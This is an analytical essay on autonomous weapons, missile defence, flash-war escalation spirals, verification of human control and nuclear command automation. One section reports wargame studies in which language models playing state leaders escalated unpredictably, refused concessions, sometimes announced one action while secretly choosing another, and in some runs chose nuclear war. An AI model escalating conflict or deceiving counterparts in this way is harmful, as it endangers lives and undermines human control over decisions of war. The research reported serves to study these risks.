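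Suppose A tells its swarm to follow B's drones back to where they came from and destroy the launchers. The interceptors would need a longer range, the ability to recognise targets on the ground, and permission to cross the border. An attack on B's airfield would need the same changes, and B may well keep its launchers there. If A also wants to hit the launchers before they fire, it has built an offensive force, even if it promises to strike only when B is about to attack.

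Governments do plan defences of this kind. President Trump's January 2025 order for a national missile shield, which he later named Golden Dome, called for ways to defeat missiles before launch as well as in flight.

### A shield that makes attacking safer

A defence can also threaten a neighbour without crossing the border. Suppose B has 400 attack drones and A has 200 interceptors, each with a 60% chance of stopping its target.

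- If B attacks first with everything, the interceptors stop about 120 drones and 280 reach the base.
- If A's bombers attack first and destroy 300 of B's drones, A can send two interceptors at each of the remaining 100. The chance that both miss is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so about 16 drones reach the base.

The interceptors reduce the damage by 30% if B starts the war and by 84% if A does. B's planners may conclude that the swarm is there to protect A's bombers from retaliation, even if A bought it because it feared B.

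The same effect is much more dangerous with nuclear weapons. A missile shield might be useless against a full attack but able to stop the few missiles an enemy has left after a first strike. Jervis therefore reversed the usual labels for nuclear forces. If neither side can protect its cities, missiles that can only retaliate are defensive, and a shield over the cities is offensive because it would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation.

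The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 reflected this logic. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to limit themselves to two missile-defence sites, later reduced to one, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. They also agreed not to build defences that were mobile or based at sea, in aircraft or in space. The United States left the treaty in 2002, saying it needed protection from smaller hostile states.

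Golden Dome goes far beyond what the treaty allowed, and its plans include interceptors in orbit. China and Russia called it deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Its supporters reply that both countries were expanding or modernising their nuclear forces anyway, and that Russia still has a missile defence around Moscow. They also argue that even an imperfect shield would make a small attack less tempting.

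The project could increase the pressure to automate. A long-range missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. An interceptor in orbit would need much of that time to reach the missile before they burn out, leaving very little time for anyone to approve the shot.

Such a shield probably could not neutralise a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report the fear that advanced AI could make a "leak-proof" missile defence possible, but also the political scientist James Fearon's reply that even superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome an opponent's countermeasures. They warn, however, that leaders who wrongly feared a first strike could still become quick to fire in a crisis. A's shield could therefore make B more dangerous even if B is wrong about what the shield can do.

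### What the neighbour could see

| Cause of the ambiguity | What A would change to attack the airfield | What B could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parts | Train the recognition software on parked aircraft | Nothing, without a spy |
| Range and mobility | Extend the flight from 6 to 16 minutes, or move the launch boxes closer | Larger drones, longer test flights, trucks near the border |
| Software | Add new targets, extend the permitted area, navigate without the base's radar | Possibly tests against dummy aircraft |
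| Striking launchers | Order the swarm to attack launchers, and make the changes above | Exercises and published doctrine |
| Shield | Nothing, because A's bombers would carry out the attack | Interceptors and bombers at the same base |

A could therefore reassure B about the swarm by keeping its drones small and setting the launch boxes in concrete. But B would then know exactly where to aim, and A would need more interceptors if none of them could circle in the air. Neither measure would reduce B's fear of the bombers.

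### Systems that observers can tell apart

Simon's reply to Madariaga holds for many automated weapons. The Phalanx gun is effective at only a mile or two, and no update could make it able to hit a distant airfield. Systems that protect a tank from incoming rockets have an even shorter range. A foreign observer can be fairly sure that a weapon is defensive if it was designed to hit munitions and is either fixed in place or very short-range. These weapons also have the best record of safe automatic fire, so a state that automates only them gets much of the benefit of automation while alarming its neighbours least.

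A state that only wants protection also has a financial reason to choose defensive autonomous weapons. Kallenborn expects them to be cheaper than offensive ones, since they don't have to travel and their owners know in advance where they will fight. He adds that the machines' unreliability may help defenders, who can more easily shape the surroundings to confuse an attacker's sensors. Russia's uncrewed combat vehicle Uran-9, for example, struggled in Syria to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away.

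But even an immobile defence can make it safer to attack somewhere else, so observers can often tell what a weapon does without knowing what its owner will do under its protection. According to Winston Churchill, Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of central Europe would change their policies once German fortifications made it impossible for France to enter Germany. The forts would free the German army to threaten countries to the east. Phalanx similarly protects ships that may carry long-range missiles.

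### How the balance changes as both sides build more

If observers cannot tell the forces apart, it matters even more which side has the advantage. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that this can change simply because both sides build more. They describe a conflict with a formula that economists call a contest success function:

expected success of the attack = F(A, D)

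A is the attacker's investment and D is the defender's, in money or weapons. Garfinkel and Dafoe increase both together and calculate the effect on the attack.

Their model of an invasion uses tanks as the unit of force. A border has ten crossing points, and at most 100 tanks from each side can usefully fight at any one of them. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its tanks evenly. The attacker concentrates its tanks but loses two for every defending tank at the points it attacks.

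| Tanks on each side | Defending tanks at each point | Points attacked | Attacking tanks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| 200 | 20 | 2 | 120 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 | 120 |
| 400 | 40 | 4 | 80 |
| 500 | 50 | 5 | 0 |

When both armies are small, growth on both sides helps the attacker, because a larger force can break through thinly defended points. Eventually the defender has enough tanks to hold every point, and the attack fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of unknown software flaws. If each side finds five of ten flaws at random, the attacker has on average 2.5 that the defender missed, but if each side finds all ten, the defender has missed none.

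They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A full defence at any one point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can provide a full defence everywhere.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a weak point.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at one.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition of a full defence everywhere. If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, four missiles out of 100 get past, or 40 out of 1,000, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. The ship cannot solve this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in one another's way.

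Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms will eventually favour the defender. Drones can hover around a target, coordinate their movements and attack several opponents in turn, which might let them cover every approach. But interceptors that destroy themselves on impact can each hit only one target, so a swarm of them would behave more like missile defence. The prediction also assumes that the main defence against a swarm is another swarm, but guns or microwaves may stop more of the attacking drones.

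The model does not show where the turning point is, so A cannot use it to work out whether 200 interceptors are enough or whether buying another 200 will only start a contest that helps B for years. The number will depend on the area, since covering the airspace around one base takes far fewer drones than covering a country. Clark, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) have found simple, though sometimes counterintuitive, rules for how the results of simulated swarm battles change with the number and design of the drones. These rules might help to locate the turning point if they also hold for real swarms.

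The model does not include decision speed, so it does not directly support removing people from decisions. It does suggest an uncomfortable choice for A. Buying 2,000 interceptors to cover every approach to its base might make A much safer from B's drones, but B would see 2,000 drones that might be able to attack B after some changes.

### Doubts about measuring the balance

Critics doubt that a measurable offence-defence balance exists. One common measure is the ratio of attacking to defending investment needed for victory. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe object that this assumes $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. In the tank example, the attacker broke through when each side had 100 tanks but not when each had 500. Garfinkel and Dafoe prefer to speak of a separate balance for each objective,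 form of conflict and pair of opponents.

Experts have struggled to measure the balance between offence and defence even after a war. The first studies of the 1973 war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had given defenders the advantage again. Five years later, Jervis noted that further research had cast doubt on this. In *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain that most writing on new military technologies has assumed, without checking, that they favour attackers. They add that research on the balance has concentrated on land wars, which makes it a poor guide to war in the air and at sea.

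A weapon's effect also depends on how an army uses it. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, assess Taiwan's drones partly by their cost and partly by how its forces would use them. They conclude that drones could help defend the island by increasing an attacker's losses and making its forces harder to supply. But this depends on whether Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its doctrine. The same drones might do little for a defending army that can't meet these conditions.

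Others dispute the effects of an offensive advantage. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, uses a formal model of two states to argue that making attack easier can sometimes improve outcomes. Fearon has suggested a possible reason, that an offensive advantage may make the result of a war less predictable and so deter cautious leaders.

These objections are good reasons to distrust any general claim that AI favours attack or defence. They apply less to narrow comparisons, such as the price of an interceptor against the price of the drone it stops. B can also work out whether A's drones can reach B's airfield without settling whether modern war favours attack or defence.

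### Proving that a person decided

B may also want to know whether a person approves each interception, particularly if its own pilots fly near the border, but it cannot tell from outside. *Governing Acceleration*, an essay by an Oxford undergraduate in the Oxford Political Review, cites analysts at the United Nations' disarmament research institute who say that a ban is very hard to verify because most military AI also has civilian uses and is built deeply into larger command systems.

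In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep records which could later prove human control. The basic idea works like this:

1. The weapon's control system records what the operator saw, what he or she ordered, and when.
2. A computer calculates a "hash" from the record, a short code that would change if anybody altered the record.
3. The state gives the hash to an international body, which cannot work out the contents of the record from it.
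4. If someone later questions an attack, inspectors examine the record, calculate its hash again, and check that the two codes match.

State A keeps its secrets unless there is an inspection, and it cannot rewrite the record after an embarrassing mistake. Random checks would make cheating risky. If 5% of A's interceptions had gone ahead without approval and inspectors examined 50 records at random, they would have a 92% chance of picking at least one unapproved interception (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The record could also show that an operator had looked at the screen for only a second before approving an interception.

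A could get round such a system by leaving some attacks out of its records, or by feeding false information into the computer before it calculates the hash. A may also refuse an inspection, because the images would reveal how well its sensors work. More importantly, records of how A has used its swarm so far cannot show that the swarm has no automatic mode, or that A will keep such a mode switched off during a war. The records would therefore help B much more to settle an argument about a past incident than to predict A's behaviour in the next crisis.

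### When a machine decides that an attack is imminent

If A lets its swarm strike B's launchers before they fire, a person or a machine has to decide that B is about to attack. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", but lawyers disagree about whether a state may act earlier. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, assumes that it may if it meets the Caroline standard, named after an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. In 1842 Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

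Webster's words describe the threat, not the speed of the defender's equipment. If B's launchers need another hour to get ready, A still has time for deliberation, and it does not gain a right to strike because its software can decide in half a second.

The software would also have to distinguish preparations for an attack from an exercise. Suppose B moves its launchers out of their shelters 200 times a year to train, and once in 20 years to attack. Even a program that never missed a real attack and mistook only 1% of the exercises for attacks would raise 40 false alarms for each real attack. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an AI system patrolling a border mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire.

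People can also mistake a non-hostile action for an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to surface. Its crew had been out of contact with Moscow for two days, and some thought war had started. The submarine had a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, the second-in-command, refused to agree to its use because he believed the Americans were not attacking.

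After a strike, A would have to justify it. Leys explains that a state claiming self-defence must prove the facts, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2003 in a case between Iran and the United States. An autonomous weapon with good sensors could make this easier by recording what happened. But a drone such as the Harpy destroys itself when it hits its target, along with any evidence it has not transmitted, and that evidence could be A's only proof that B was preparing to attack.

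The court also held that the test of necessity is "strict and objective". Some scholars think that what a state reasonably believed at the time can still count, but Leys expects it to count for less when autonomous weapons are involved. It may be impossible to reconstruct why an AI system predicted an attack, so judges will find it easier to ask whether an attack was really coming. Under that test, A could not excuse a mistaken strike by saying that its software had reported high confidence.

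Leys thinks that, with the right rules, autonomous weapons could make states more likely to obey the law and less likely to escalate by accident. This seems possible because a crew that expects a missile to kill it within seconds has a strong reason to shoot first, whereas A loses no lives if an unmanned interceptor waits too long. A could therefore order the swarm to hold back until B's drones had crossed the border, and accept the loss of some interceptors. But A would then give up the chance to destroy the launchers early, and would need enough interceptors to deal with everything they fired.

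## What happens when automated defences react to each other

Even if country A's swarm holds back at the border, B might also program its launchers to fire automatically whenever A's interceptors come too close. One interceptor that strayed over the border could then set off B's launchers, and the drones they fired would set off the rest of A's swarm, before either government had decided anything. People who worry about such a flash war usually compare it to the Flash Crash, a sudden collapse in American share prices on 6 May 2010.

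### The Flash Crash

Share indices were already more than 4% down that afternoon when they fell another 5% to 6% within minutes. They then recovered almost as fast, according to the SEC, the American stock-market regulator. Much of the trouble began in the market for the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. Trading programs reacted to one another in this order:

1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 E-minis to protect a share portfolio against further losses. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that it aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
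2. For about nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, absorbed the first wave of selling.
3. Over the next three minutes, they sold aggressively. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster.
4. Too few other investors wanted to buy, so the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves for about a minute and a half.
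5. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds.

The fund manager's program was flawed because it treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If traders then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 100,000, it would sell 9,000, even though nobody wanted more of them.

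During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry them out (IFM). Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. Slides for a meeting that the SEC held with the futures regulator later that month also show the rebound starting during the pause. Yet FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51. The pause therefore helped by giving everyone else time to stop reacting to the program that had fed the fall.

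CME, which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on one seller. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was selling. The first figure is a fair reminder that the market was already nervous. But the program's 9% rule would have produced roughly the second figure however much harm the program did. Members of a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well, but warned that it might be too short after a big news event (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

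### Where the comparison with war fails

War has no equivalent of a trading halt or of the market's ability to correct itself. When prices fall too far, some investors see a bargain and buy, which pushes prices up again. A defence that has lost half its radars gets no such help, and its weakness may invite another attack. The sinking of a ship also can't be undone, whereas exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices during the Flash Crash.

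Trading programs interact every day, so their owners learn how rival programs tend to behave. A military can usually test its software only against a guess at how the enemy's software behaves, because each side keeps its programs secret.

Other differences make automated reactions less likely to spiral in war than in trading. A missile can be used only once, whereas traders can resell the same contract indefinitely. Weapons also take time to arrive. Even with bigger batteries, A's interceptors would need 16 minutes to reach B's airfield, long enough for people to notice a mistake. The comparison with trading therefore fits cyberattacks, jamming and automatic alerts better than it fits drones, unless each side's software responds as soon as it detects a launch.

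### A response multiplier

In a simple model of how a small incident grows, two sides, A and B, each answer the other's last action with m times as much force. If m is 1.2 and A sends ten drones by mistake, B answers with 12 and A replies with 14.4. Force grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 with each exchange (one action by each side), so after ten exchanges it is about 38 times as great (1.44¹⁰).

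| Each side's multiplier | Growth per exchange | Force after ten exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | × 0.64 | About 1% of the original |
| 1.0 | × 1 | Unchanged |
| 1.2 | × 1.44 | About 38 times the original |
| 1.5 | × 2.25 | About 3,300 times the original |

Ten exchanges take 20 seconds if each one takes two seconds, and ten days if each one takes a day. Force grows by the same amount in both cases, because speed does not appear in the formula. Speed matters because it determines whether anyone has time to lower the multiplier. People who have the time may still not use it. The crisis of 1914 took more than five weeks to grow from an assassination into a general European war.

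Machines can also run out of control slowly. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a biology textbook. The first kept its price at 0.9983 times the second's, while the second kept its price at about 1.27 times the first's. The prices changed roughly once a day and passed $23 million before the sellers corrected them. At that rate, a price starting at $40 would take about eight weeks to get that high. The sellers had plenty of time to intervene but weren't watching.

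One of those multipliers was below 1, but the price still rose because the product of the two was above 1. The same rule means one side can sometimes stop a spiral alone. If A answers each attack with 1.5 times as much force, B needs a multiplier below 0.67 (1 ÷ 1.5) to stop it. B would then have to answer 15 drones with fewer than ten, which a government under attack may find hard to accept.

Misreading can also push two restrained sides over the threshold. Suppose each side intends to respond with 0.9 times the other's force but overestimates that force by 25%. Each response is then 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 times as strong as the one before, and force grows more than tenfold after each side has responded ten times. Each side would believe that it was holding back while the other escalated.

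In a real spiral, the sides eventually run out of weapons. If sides A and B each have 200 drones, A starts by sending one, and each side responds with 1.2 times as many as the other just sent, A runs out in the thirteenth exchange. That takes less than half a minute if an exchange lasts two seconds. If each side instead waits for the other's drones to finish a 16-minute flight before responding, it takes about seven hours.

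### What sets the multiplier

The designers of an automated defence largely choose its multiplier. Their most important choice is what it may attack. If A's swarm shoots down ten drones and stops there, B has lost only drones it did not expect to get back, and its software has no new attack to respond to. If the swarm also strikes the launchers, B has lost equipment and perhaps people on its own territory. A defence that only intercepts therefore has a multiplier close to zero, provided the other side's sensors do not register the interceptors as an attack.

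Designers also decide what triggers a response. Software that reacts to a launch may respond to a test or an accident. Waiting until drones cross the border provides better evidence but leaves less time to respond. A cap on the number of weapons the system may use without a new human order would keep the exchange from growing beyond that level, though the two sides could go on fighting at the cap until someone intervened.

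The model assumes that a smaller action draws a smaller response, which may not be true of a real system. *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (Laird, 2020) describes a hypothetical state that reduces its attacks to show restraint or make room for talks. The opponent's autonomous weapons, if programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity, might respond to the lull by attacking harder.

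Automated systems can escalate a crisis by raising military readiness, even if they don't fire weapons. In a fictional scenario from NDU Press (2018), the publisher of the US National Defense University, China connects an AI system's recommendations directly to its logistics, cyber, space and energy systems, which then raise their own readiness without waiting for a person. A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship carrying secret equipment, and an American carrier group arrives ten minutes later, while Vietnam is preparing for an exercise. Software could easily misclassify these coincidences as a plan. If the United States had a similar system, that system might raise American readiness in response, and commanders could find both forces ready for war before anyone had fired.

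### Wargames with machines and people

The best-known experiment on this subject is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran to see how deterrence changes when machines make some of the decisions. In their 2020 report, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, they found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. They also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

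RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends testing more scenarios. The result shows that experienced planners should take this kind of escalation seriously. However, a wargame cannot show how often it would happen, because the outcome depends on what the designers assume about machines that mostly do not exist yet.

The players also used autonomy as a signal, changing their systems' settings to show resolve. Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, explains when this might work, using an unmanned blockade much like the one in Horowitz's Cuban example. For the signal to work, the ships must behave predictably and the opponent must believe the warning.

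Both conditions are hard to meet, because militaries keep their software secret and cannot test it against every situation. The tactic would also lead a state that wants to look determined to switch its systems to automatic at the tensest moment of a crisis, when false alarms are most dangerous.

Other games give less cause for alarm. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying how much AI the players' rival had. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports no observable effect on strategy, and players still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. This is evidence against the idea that a rival's AI alone makes people panic. But the trial studied human uncertainty about a rival and did not test how two machines respond to each other.

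The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) compared a human version of the US National Security Council with an AI version. The AI council was more cautious. In the simulation, China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI council but backed down against the more aggressive humans. One comparison proves little, but it suggests that a low multiplier can also fail if an opponent mistakes restraint for weakness.

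### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also let large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival states. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models without human oversight. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some runs ended in the use of nuclear weapons, according to the team's Stanford HAI policy brief. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback, a common way to make models follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

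These models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both players announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

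At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meaning smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, which included threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war happened three times.

GPT-5.2 played much more aggressively when the scenario set a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. The finding still matters for the fear of moving second, because a player that expects to lose at a known time has less to gain by waiting.

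Two features of the game made escalation more likely. After each turn, the side with the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who matched the opponent's action gained nothing, so the rules rewarded a multiplier above 1. Each nuclear-level action also had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming a more severe one, and only the player who took it knew that the escalation was unintended. At 10% per action, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.9²⁰).

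Accidents turned two of GPT-5.2's choices into all-out nuclear war. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a larger but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. The game illustrates how an error can push a player past a limit it was trying to stay below, but Payne assumed how often such errors happen.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models show how the models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They suspect that the models escalate because strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and models learn from those statements.

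This objection matters less when the question is how machines would react to each other. A bigger problem is that the experiments used chatbots playing heads of state, and nobody runs a missile battery that way. The results are more relevant to AI that advises leaders than to software that chooses which drone to intercept.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, obtained a different result. Their AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

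League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's games. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing each feature separately. Their result is only partly reassuring, because a military would always give its system an objective. But it suggests that a system told to "protect this base" might be much safer than one told to "win this dispute".

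### Nuclear warning and Petrov

Leaders facing a nuclear attack are under the same kind of time pressure as a ship's crew, but they have minutes rather than seconds. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 12. If detecting and assessing the attack takes five minutes, reaching and briefing the leader takes five, and sending the order and launching takes another five, the leader has 15 minutes to decide how to respond to the land-based missile. The submarine's missile would arrive three minutes before a response could be launched, even if the leader decided instantly.

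A state that depends on launching before enemy missiles arrive may therefore feel it has to automate. But a quick response is valuable only if the warning is correct. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites apparently mistook sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the flames of missile launches, and Stanislav Petrov rejected the false alarm. Tensions were already high. Scharre notes in *Army of None* (2018) that President Reagan had announced a planned missile shield that spring, and that Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the alarm.

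Some invented numbers show why Petrov's doubts were reasonable. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was one in 100,000, and the new system gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if the system never missed a real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Petrov also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. If only one attack in 50 would begin with so few, and false alarms usually looked like this one, the probability that this alarm was real falls to about 0.02%.

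Programmers could build this reasoning into a computer by making it ignore small attacks until radar confirms them. But they would have to anticipate the problem, and an enemy who learned the rule could exploit it. Petrov's case is also weaker evidence for human judgement than people often suppose. His job was to report the alarm, not to launch missiles, so his superiors might have rejected it too. He later said that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would probably have reported an attack, so the safeguard depended on who was on duty.

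### Perimeter and the fear of losing command

Leaders may also fear that an attack will kill them or cut their communications before they can respond. They can plan to launch early, give subordinates authority in advance, or have a machine help with the response. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack prevented them from reaching him. This made retaliation more certain, but it also allowed more people to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

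The Soviet Perimeter system combined delegation with automation. By most accounts, it worked like this:

1. Officers switched the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as tremors, flashes and radiation.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it detected explosions and got no answer, it passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
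5. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Requiring several signs at once reduces the risk of error. If the chance of a false sign of explosions is one in 1,000 and the chance of a broken link is one in 100, the chance of both is one in 100,000, provided they are independent. But a single accident with a nuclear weapon near Moscow could cause both, so multiplying the two probabilities would understate the risk. The officers in the bunker would be the last check, with little information and possibly no way to contact anyone who knew more.

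Supporters of a system like Perimeter can argue that it makes leaders less hasty. Soviet leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether an alarm was real, because retaliation would follow even if they died. But they kept the system secret, so it could not deter an attacker who did not know about it.

According to an article in War on the Rocks, a weapon that nobody can recall makes a threat of retaliation believable because no leader can lose the nerve to carry it out, but it also means nobody can stop a war that starts by mistake. The strategist Adam Lowther has nevertheless argued that the United States may need an "automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", as quoted in Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*. His argument is strongest for a state whose forces would not survive a first strike. A state with missile submarines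 hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so it gains much less from an automatic launch.

Fast conventional weapons could also create pressure to use nuclear weapons. Laird imagines NATO using swarms to destroy Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad during a war in the Baltic. NATO might intend only to push back an invasion, but Russia's nuclear forces may depend on some of the same radars and command posts. Russian leaders could therefore think the attack was aimed at their nuclear deterrent and consider using it while they still could.

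### How automation can calm a crisis

Automation can also give leaders more time. In the submarine missile example, assessment and briefing took ten minutes. If software cut this to two, the leader would have five minutes to decide instead of none, and a person would still make the decision. This would help only if the faster assessment were as reliable as the slow one. A more sensitive warning system that doubled the number of false alarms could cancel much of the benefit.

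Removing crews from danger can make an incident less likely to escalate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. He might have decided differently if an American crew had died.

However, governments may take more risks with machines. Sacks warns that lower casualties could remove a political barrier to military action, and RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones. Suppose ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft each have a 2% chance of starting a war. If unmanned aircraft halve the chance per incident but states risk 30 incidents a year, the expected number of wars rises from 0.2 to 0.3 a year.

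Successful interception can reduce the pressure to retaliate. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which said that it and its allies had stopped 99% of them. Israel answered with a small strike. If hundreds of people had died, its government would have found restraint much harder. The defences gave leaders time but did not settle the dispute. Iran attacked again in October, Israel retaliated more heavily, and the two countries fought a war in June 2025.

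### Encounters between automated systems so far

There is no public record of two opposing automated weapon systems driving each other into a flash war. Such systems already meet in combat, but usually in ways that give them little chance to escalate. A Shahed drone on a preset route, for example, cannot respond to an interceptor by calling in a larger attack, so the air battles over Ukraine mostly show that automated interception alone does not create an escalatory spiral.

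Loitering munitions come a little closer to automated systems reacting to each other. A Harpy, for example, may attack the radar of a battery that automatically fires back at it. The encounter ends when one destroys the other, because neither can bring in more weapons. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery's radar reportedly set off a warning in an American aircraft, but it was the pilot who then fired on the battery, and the chain of reactions went no further.

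The machines in DARPA's 2016 cyber contest could not damage other systems because the organisers had cut their network off from the outside world. The contest showed that machines can fight each other within limits that people set, but real opponents would have no organiser to enforce those limits.

Evidence is missing on how two defences interact when both can launch new attacks without human approval. States have little reason to publish near misses, and such systems may never have faced each other. A military could simulate thousands of fights between two copies of its own software and measure the multiplier. This would reveal some dangerous rules before a crisis, though a rival's software might behave differently.

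## Ways to reduce the pressure to automate

A government that has removed every dangerous rule from its software may still believe it had no choice but to use the software. This belief is step 5 of the argument, that a state must automate its defence because a defence that waits for people fails. But a state must automate only if it has no other way to survive a faster attack. It can adopt some alternatives alone, while others need its rival's agreement.

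### Surviving the first blow

Premise 2 is that speed decides some fights. A state can weaken this premise by making sure it does not lose everything in the first minutes. Britain, for example, has kept at least one nuclear missile submarine on patrol since 1969, and the missiles are normally at several days' notice to fire. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government. Even if an enemy struck London within minutes, the submarine could still retaliate a week later.

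This security is expensive. Britain has budgeted £31 billion for four replacement submarines, with another £10 billion in reserve. The submarines also deter only attacks serious enough to make a nuclear response believable, so they do little to protect an air base from drones. They would stop deterring attacks if an enemy learned to track them, which Horowitz thinks unlikely.

A state without nuclear weapons can apply the same idea through dispersal, decoys and hardening. Suppose it has 60 missile trucks and needs 20 of them to do unacceptable damage to its rival. The rival can fire 100 missiles a day, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the rival knows where all the trucks are, it can send two missiles at 40 of them and one at each of the other 20, which leaves about six trucks.

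Now suppose the state adds 180 decoys that the rival cannot tell from real trucks. The rival then faces 240 possible targets, so about 25 of its 100 missiles will go to real trucks, and they will destroy 20 of them.

| Attack (one a day) | Trucks left without decoys | Trucks left with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 40 |
| Second | 0 | 20 |
| Third | 0 | 3 |

Decoys give the state's leaders almost two days to order a launch, because 20 trucks remain until the third attack. Without decoys, they must give the order before the first missiles land. The rival's computers may choose all 100 targets in a second, but this doesn't change how many trucks survive. A state in this position can let people take several hours to decide whether to strike back.

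Decoys can be cheap. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers in Ukraine had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. But decoys work less well when the attacker gets better at recognising them. If the rival's sensors identified 120 of the 180 decoys, only 20 trucks would survive the first attack, and the leaders would have less than a day. Progress in image recognition could bring back some of the pressure to automate that decoys remove.

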